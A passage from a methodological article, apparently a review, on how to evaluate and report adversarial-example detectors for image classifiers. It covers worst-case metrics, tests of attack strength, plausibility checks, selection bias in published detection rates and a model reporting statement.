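Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built a single error measure on the same idea. They train a classifier to become less confident as an image moves away from a training example, so that it can reject altered images. For N test inputs xₙ with labels yₙ, a classifier f with top probability c, alterations δ of size at most ε and a threshold τ, the confidence-thresholded robust error is

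RErr(τ) = Σₙ max{ 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ } / Σₙ max{ 1[c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and an input with no accepted version adds nothing to the numerator. The denominator counts inputs with at least one accepted version, and the numerator counts those with an accepted version that has the wrong label. If 950 of 1,000 inputs have an accepted version and 190 of these have a wrong one, the error is 20%. The unaltered input counts as a version (δ = 0), so the denominator is usually close to N.

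Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using only clean data, choosing it on 1,000 held-out images so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of those it labels correctly. The attacks therefore don't influence the threshold, and the same one applies to every attack. But the 1% limit doesn't count clean images that the classifier mislabels. On CIFAR-10, the error on clean images fell from 10.1% to 6.7% after rejection, which implies that the classifier rejected roughly 4.6% of all clean images, most of them misclassified.

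The experimenters ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident adversarial version of each image. On SVHN, their classifier had an error of 39.1% on these images, but only 23.6% under the most effective single attack run. For a classifier with standard adversarial training, which learns from attacked images, the figures were 56.0% and 52.1%. Their classifier's lead would have been 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9 if they had used only the most effective single run.

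On CIFAR-10, the neighbour-distance and Mahalanobis detectors had errors of 99.0% and 94.1%, even though the attacks ignored these detectors' scores.

None of these measures penalizes a detector for rejecting an attacked input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a self-driving car may need a human to step in if it rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues' classifier rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, but 99.3% of digits could be altered by no more than 0.02 per pixel so that it rejected them. Chen and colleagues propose a curve that shows this problem by varying a fraction α from 0 to 1. Rejecting an input altered by up to αε counts as an error, as does accepting a wrong label for an input altered by up to ε. At α = 0, rejecting an altered input is not penalized, and at α = 1 every rejection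 is an error.

### Check that the attacks are strong enough

A worst-case score is only as reliable as the attacks used to compute it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test an attack by planting adversarial examples and checking whether it finds them.

For each clean input, the experimenter draws random points well inside the allowed distance and others exactly at that distance, replacing any in the second set that the detector flags. They then keep the classifier's hidden layers and train a new final layer to separate the two sets. This guarantees that every point at the maximum distance is an undetected adversarial example. If the original attack often fails to find one, its failures against the real system are weak evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed in at least 95% of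 these tests.

An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the original test, because the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task. An inverted test covers that case by planting examples that the detector does flag and requiring the attack to find them. A sound attack should pass both tests.

The original attacks failed for 11 of 13 published defences, three of which used detectors. For one detector, the original attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that scored 99% and cut the system's accuracy under attack from the published 99% to below 12%.

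A flawed evaluation can still pass the test, as happened with the other two defences. In one evaluation, the attack pushed inputs away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test cannot detect this error because its modified classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs. For the other defence, the test was so easy that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse.

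### Check whether the result is plausible

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that requires no new attack. In the paper, a system with a detector counts as robust on an input at distance ε if it accepts the clean input with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. One can use such a system to build a classifier that has no reject option and is robust at distance ε/2.

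If the original system accepts an input, the new classifier copies its label. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 for a point that the system accepts and copies that point's label. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find a point, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. In either case, the point whose label the classifier copies is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The system labels every accepted point within that distance correctly, so the new classifier is right.

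A detection result at ε thus implies a classification result at ε/2, so one can compare it with the best known robust classifiers. Many papers report only error rates, so Tramèr estimates that robust accuracy is at least 1 minus the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the error on clean inputs. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at ε/2. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at that distance.

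The results of 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier better than the state of the art at the time. The next table shows five of the 12.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
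| Density and variation | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yu and colleagues' combined tests | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The count does not distinguish large margins from small ones. Nine of the 12 detectors beat the best classifier by more than 10 points, but the last one in the table beats it by only two, which is plausible. Most of the papers had also tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr reads their results as claims about every attack within the distance. The comparison does not apply to a paper that limits its claim to attackers who are unaware of the detector.

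The proof requires a true distance measure, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement. The search is also far too slow to run in practice, so calling a result implausible assumes that unlimited computation would not make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr gives evidence for this assumption but does not prove it. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data.

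Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, show that the assumption does not hold for every task. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial, has many valid answers per input and allows arbitrary inputs. They note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting. For image classifiers tested on slightly altered images, Tramèr's comparison is still a good reason to distrust a surprising result.

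Certified detectors don't depend on a choice of attacks, because a proof covers every alteration within a given distance. Tramèr found that such results fit his reduction closely. A certified CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at half that distance, 4/255. But certification can lead to false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that one margin-based detector flagged 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images at an L2 distance of 0.5, and 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained.

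### Are worst-case scores too costly and too pessimistic?

Testing a range of attacks takes a lot of computation. Stutz and colleagues' two gradient attacks together take 21,000 steps per image, so running them on 1,000 images takes as many gradient computations as 420 passes through CIFAR-10's training set.

An experimenter can avoid much of this computation by running the attacks that need the least computation first and stopping work on an input once one version has fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, since that version settles the input's worst-case result. But with early stopping, which results are missing depends on detection, so detection rates by confidence group would be biased. The experimenter should estimate those rates on a random subset of inputs that goes through every attack.

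Whether the score is too pessimistic depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who picks a version without regard to the detector faces the average detection rate, which is 65.5% for detector A with the ordinary mix. An attacker who knows which kind of example A handles worst, but must commit to it in advance, faces a detection rate of 40%. Only an attacker who can test every version of an input before sending one faces the per-input worst case, which is between 5% and 40%. Goodfellow acknowledges that some attackers lack the time to run these tests, or would lose their accounts while running them without a private copy of the system.

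For ordinary monitoring, the average detection rate is often the right figure. An operator who wants to estimate how many attacks got through last month needs a rate weighted by how often each attack arrives, and a worst-case score would greatly overstate that number. The operator's records over-represent the attacks that the detector caught, so it is safer to try several sets of weights. Supporting a claim that the detector withstands deliberate evasion still requires a worst-case score, measured with attacks that take the detector into account.

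## Judge a published detection rate

Readers usually cannot rerun the attacks behind a published detection rate, so they have to work out from the paper which inputs the rate describes. The inclusion rules may be spread over several places. The best place to start is the experimental set-up, looking for phrases such as "we retain" or "successful examples", followed by the attack settings, metric definitions, table captions and appendix.

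### Six questions to ask

1. How many inputs did the experimenters attack, and how did they choose them? Without an answer, a reader cannot calculate the undetected success rate or tell whether the source inputs were unusually easy to attack.

2. How many attacks succeeded, and what counted as success? Without an answer, the detection rate could describe either all attempts or only those that fooled the classifier.

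3. How many successes did the experimenters drop for low confidence, and on what scale did they measure it? Without an answer, the kept share is unknown, so a reader cannot put bounds on the rate for all successes.

4. Did they fix the detection threshold and the detector's other settings before they saw the test results? Without an answer, a reader cannot expect the same detection and false positive rates on new inputs.

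5. Did competing detectors face the same examples? Without an answer, a reader cannot credit the detectors with the difference in their results.

6. Did the detector learn from similarly filtered examples? Without an answer, a reader cannot predict how it would perform on examples that the filter removes.

If a paper omits details about how its test samples were selected, readers can't check for selection bias. The omission isn't evidence of bias, and the test set may still be representative.

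### When the success rule matters

Not knowing whether an evaluation dropped failed attacks sometimes makes no difference. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used adversarial images to test 16 detectors designed to flag inputs unlike the training data. They report attack success rates from 59% to 100%, but not whether they dropped the failed attacks.

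On CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded 59.21% of the time, and a detector that uses the classifier's top probability had an AUROC of 0.811 against it. If the test set contains only successful attacks, 0.811 is the AUROC on successful attacks. If it also contains failed attacks, 0.811 is an average over both groups, and the AUROC on successful attacks could be anything from 0.68 to 1. It would be 0.68 if the detector ranked every failed attack as more suspicious than every clean image. PGD succeeded 99.88% of the time, so the same calculation gives a range only about 0.001 wide, and the few failures could hardly affect the results.

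Some papers credit the detector for attacks that fail to fool the classifier. *KoALA* (2025) counts an attacked input as a true positive if the detector flags it or the system still labels it correctly. A detector that never raises an alarm would then have a true positive rate of 40% if the classifier resisted 40% of attacks. This is a reasonable measure of a whole system, but it is not comparable with an ordinary detection rate.

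*KoALA* also splits its inputs by whether they meet the condition of its main theorem, that the classes are far enough apart. It gives the counts for both groups, so readers can see how much the condition affects the result.

### Inclusion rules in six recent papers

Three of the papers compared here use vision-language models, which process both images and text.

- Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect models similar to CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Their detector compares each image with 70 general text prompts and looks for unusual patterns in the scores.
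- Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP to protect other image classifiers. They compare each image with ten prompts about noise and tampering.
- *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, which protects a model that describes images. It counts how many internal features associated with attacks an image activates.

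The other three protect ordinary image classifiers.

- *Learning to Verify* trains a second network to check the classifier's label.
- Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measure how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when they add random noise to the image.
- Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis, trains small networks to imitate the classifier's features on clean images, then flags images on which the imitation is poor.

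In the table, "not stated" means that the main text gives no answer.

| Paper | Source inputs | Success rule | Confidence rule | Clean controls | Metric | Adversarial examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Verify* | Test images the classifier labels correctly | Classifier outputs the target class | No minimum in the stated rule | Test images; threshold set on separate clean images | AUROC, detection rate, share of successes missed | 1,000 per test, 100 for each target class |
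| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 15% of each dataset; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Images from the same 15%; number not stated | AUROC | Not stated |
| Krakover and colleagues | Two datasets; number not stated | Label must change, but treatment of failures not stated | Not stated | Number not stated | AUROC | Not stated |
| SAEgis | 100 images per dataset | Not stated | Not stated | 100 test images; threshold set on 100 others | Precision, detection rate, F1 | 100 per dataset |
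| Pu and colleagues | Three image datasets; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Number not stated | AUROC | Not stated |
| Rojas | 10,000 images | None; failures stay in | None | The same 10,000 images, unaltered | AUROC up to a 20% false positive rate | 10,000 |

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum confidence. Rojas deliberately keeps the failed attacks because he wants the detector to catch altered images even before they fool the classifier. His plots show the classifier's accuracy beside the detection results, so readers can estimate how many attacks failed. His metric is the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02.

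The SAEgis experimenters seem to have dropped no adversarial examples, since they used 100 images to make them and the test set contains 100. But a successful attack is less clearly defined here than for a classifier. The attacks try to change the model's description of an image, so there may be no wrong class or target-class confidence to measure. A paper on such a model needs another success rule, such as whether the description matches the one the attacker wanted.

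### Would a confidence filter have mattered?

A reader can sometimes tell from a detector's design how filtering the examples would affect its detection rate. Pu and colleagues expect adversarial images to lie near the decision boundary, so a filter that kept only high-confidence examples would remove many of the images their detector is meant to catch. They made their examples with an attack library's default settings, but a reader can't learn from those settings which examples they kept.

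The formula in *A Few Large Shifts* also depends on confidence. One of its two scores includes the logarithm of the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is undecided. With two classes, raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.06 and lowers this score by about 2.5, if nothing else changes. However, the detector standardises both scores and adds their squares, so an unusually low score also counts as suspicious. A filter could therefore raise or lower the detection rate.

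Another clue is how well a detector performs using only the classifier's top probability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested one on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With one of the image encoders, it separated Carlini–Wagner examples from clean images with an AUROC of 0.9998, while their own detector scored 0.995. On CIFAR-10, the top-probability detector scored only 0.70 with the same encoder and the same κ of 10.

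The classifier's confidence on the attacked images in the Tiny-ImageNet test must have been either much higher or much lower than on the clean ones. A high AUROC there does not show that a detector can find anything other than unusual confidence. The top-probability detector beat the proposed one in 6 of 15 tests on Tiny-ImageNet, but in none on CIFAR-10 or STL-10.

### Settings chosen on the test data

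Krakover and colleagues compared four ways of combining their prompt scores on what they call a validation set, and chose the best. The chosen method's validation results for all seven attacks are identical to those in their main table for the same classifier, so either they made the choice on the test images or one of the tables is mislabelled. The choice gained little, since the average AUROC was 0.925 for the chosen method and 0.915 for the next best. But they also picked the prompts by their performance on the validation set, and a reader cannot tell how much that improved the results.

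SAEgis chose its layers and number of features in a preliminary test of one attack, with features selected on one dataset and tested on medical images. The same combination appears among the 12 results for transfer between datasets. Leaving it out lowers the average F1 only from 94.4% to 94.3%, so this overlap does not explain the good result, although the other tests on medical images may also have benefited from these choices.

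The detection threshold needs the same check. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) compares a range of thresholds and highlights 0.1, at which detection accuracy exceeded 75% for most attacks. A reader should find out which images were used to choose 0.1 and how many clean images the detector flags at that threshold.

If a paper gives precision but no false positive rate, a reader can recover the rate. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a precision of P and a detection rate of D,

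false positive rate = D · (1 − P) / P

SAEgis has a target false positive rate of 2%. When its makers set the threshold on medical images and tested on ordinary photographs, the detector caught every example from one recent attack, with a precision of 84%. It must therefore have flagged 19% of the clean photographs. In a similar test, a baseline also caught every adversarial image, but its precision was 50%, so it flagged every clean image too.

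### Comparisons on unequal examples

Krakover and colleagues compare their detector with two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one tuned for each attack and one not. For two of the four classifiers, they left out the Mahalanobis results on one attack because of the computation required. For those two classifiers, the Mahalanobis averages therefore cover six attacks, while the averages for their own detector cover seven. The next table gives the average AUROC for one of the two, ConvNeXt-Tiny.

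| Detector | Published average | Average over the same six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Krakover and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.828 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned for each attack | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Mahalanobis, not tuned for each attack | 0.834 | 0.834 |

On the same attacks, their detector drops from second place to third. The missing attack was one that it handled well.

An attacker who knows about a detector has to aim the attack at that particular detector, so tests with such attackers cannot use the same adversarial examples for every detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated new examples for each detector, using the same data splits and attack settings. Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.793 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.693 for the best alternative.

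A reader still needs the attack's success rate against each detector. An attack that also has to evade a detector may fool the classifier less often, so the test sets for some detectors may contain more failed attacks than others, or fewer examples if the experimenters dropped the failures.

### What the detector learned from

*Learning to Verify* trains its detector only on PGD examples with a limit on the change to each pixel. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 39% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 but only 2.7% of examples from a Carlini–Wagner-style attack with an L2 limit, which is less than the 5% that random guessing would catch. But on STL-10 it caught 47% of the PGD examples and 62% of the Carlini–Wagner-style examples, so a mismatch between training and test attacks does not always lower the detection rate.

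These rates also depend on the quota of 100 examples per target class. If an attack succeeds more easily for some target classes than others, its successes in practice will have a different mix of target classes. A reader would need the detection rate for each class to adjust for this.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC of 0.996 against Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 when trained on the same attack, and 0.904 when trained on PGD. Both versions used the same image encoder.

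### Bounds from published counts

*Extending XReason* (2025) reports enough counts to calculate bounds. It tests a model that classifies network traffic as normal or malicious. The experimenters altered all 8,853 test inputs, which changed the model's prediction for 2,821 of them. Their detector flagged 1,731 of those 2,821, a detection rate of 61.4%.

The experimenters kept only the successful attempts, which were 31.9% of the total. The bounds derived earlier for a confidence filter apply to any filter, including this one. If the detector flagged none of the 6,032 failures, its rate over all attempts would be 1,731 / 8,853, or 19.6%. If it flagged all of them, the rate would be 87.7%. The undetected success rate is exactly 1,090 / 8,853, or 12.3%.

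The counts also give bounds on a rate that matters more to a network's operator. An intruder wants malicious traffic to pass as normal, and the attack achieved this for 2,044 of the 3,058 inputs that the model had first classified as malicious. The other 777 successes made apparently normal traffic look malicious.

Even if the detector flagged all 777 of those, it flagged at least 1,731 − 777 = 954 of the 2,044, and it flagged at most 1,731. Its detection rate on disguised malicious traffic is therefore between 47% and 85%. Between 10% and 36% of the 3,058 inputs got past both the model and the detector, so the overall undetected success rate of 12.3% could greatly understate this risk.

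### Unrepresentative data is a separate problem

A security study can also mislead because its original data do not represent the systems where people will use its results. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes contradictory rankings of intrusion detection methods. In one study, random forests came first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network. In each of two other studies, a different kind of neural network came first. Le thinks differences in evaluation design explain these contradictions better than differences between the algorithms do, and recommends that authors state which population a result applies to.

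Data from a single company's network may contain too few of the attacks that other companies face. Fixing this requires new data, because the experimenter never collected the missing cases. A confidence filter, in contrast, removes examples that the experimenter has already made. A paper can have one problem without the other. For instance, the experimenter might choose source images at random but keep only high-confidence adversarial examples.

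### A model reporting statement

An author can answer all six questions in a short paragraph. This example uses the earlier figures for detector A and invented details for the rest.

> We drew 1,250 test images at random from those that the classifier labels correctly, and made one untargeted attack on each. The attack changed the label of 1,000 images. We kept all of these successes, whatever their confidence, and the detector flagged 655 (65.5%). It flagged 160 of the 400 with a target-class confidence below 0.7, 210 of the 300 from 0.7 to just under 0.9, and 285 of the 300 at 0.9 or above. Of all 1,250 attempts, 345 (27.6%) fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. Before scoring any test image, we set the detection threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 2,000 separate clean images. On 2,000 new clean images, including those that the classifier mislabels, the false positive rate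 was 5.2%. We trained the detector on unfiltered successes of the same attack, made from training images. We scored every detector we compared on the same test examples. The attack ignored the detectors, so these results do not measure how well they withstand deliberate evasion. We publish the logits, attack settings and detector scores for every attempt, including the failures.

An author who does filter by confidence should replace the third sentence.

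> We kept only the 300 successes with a target-class confidence of at least 0.9, a threshold we set before running the detector. The detector flagged 285 of these (95%) and 370 of the 700 we left out (52.9%).
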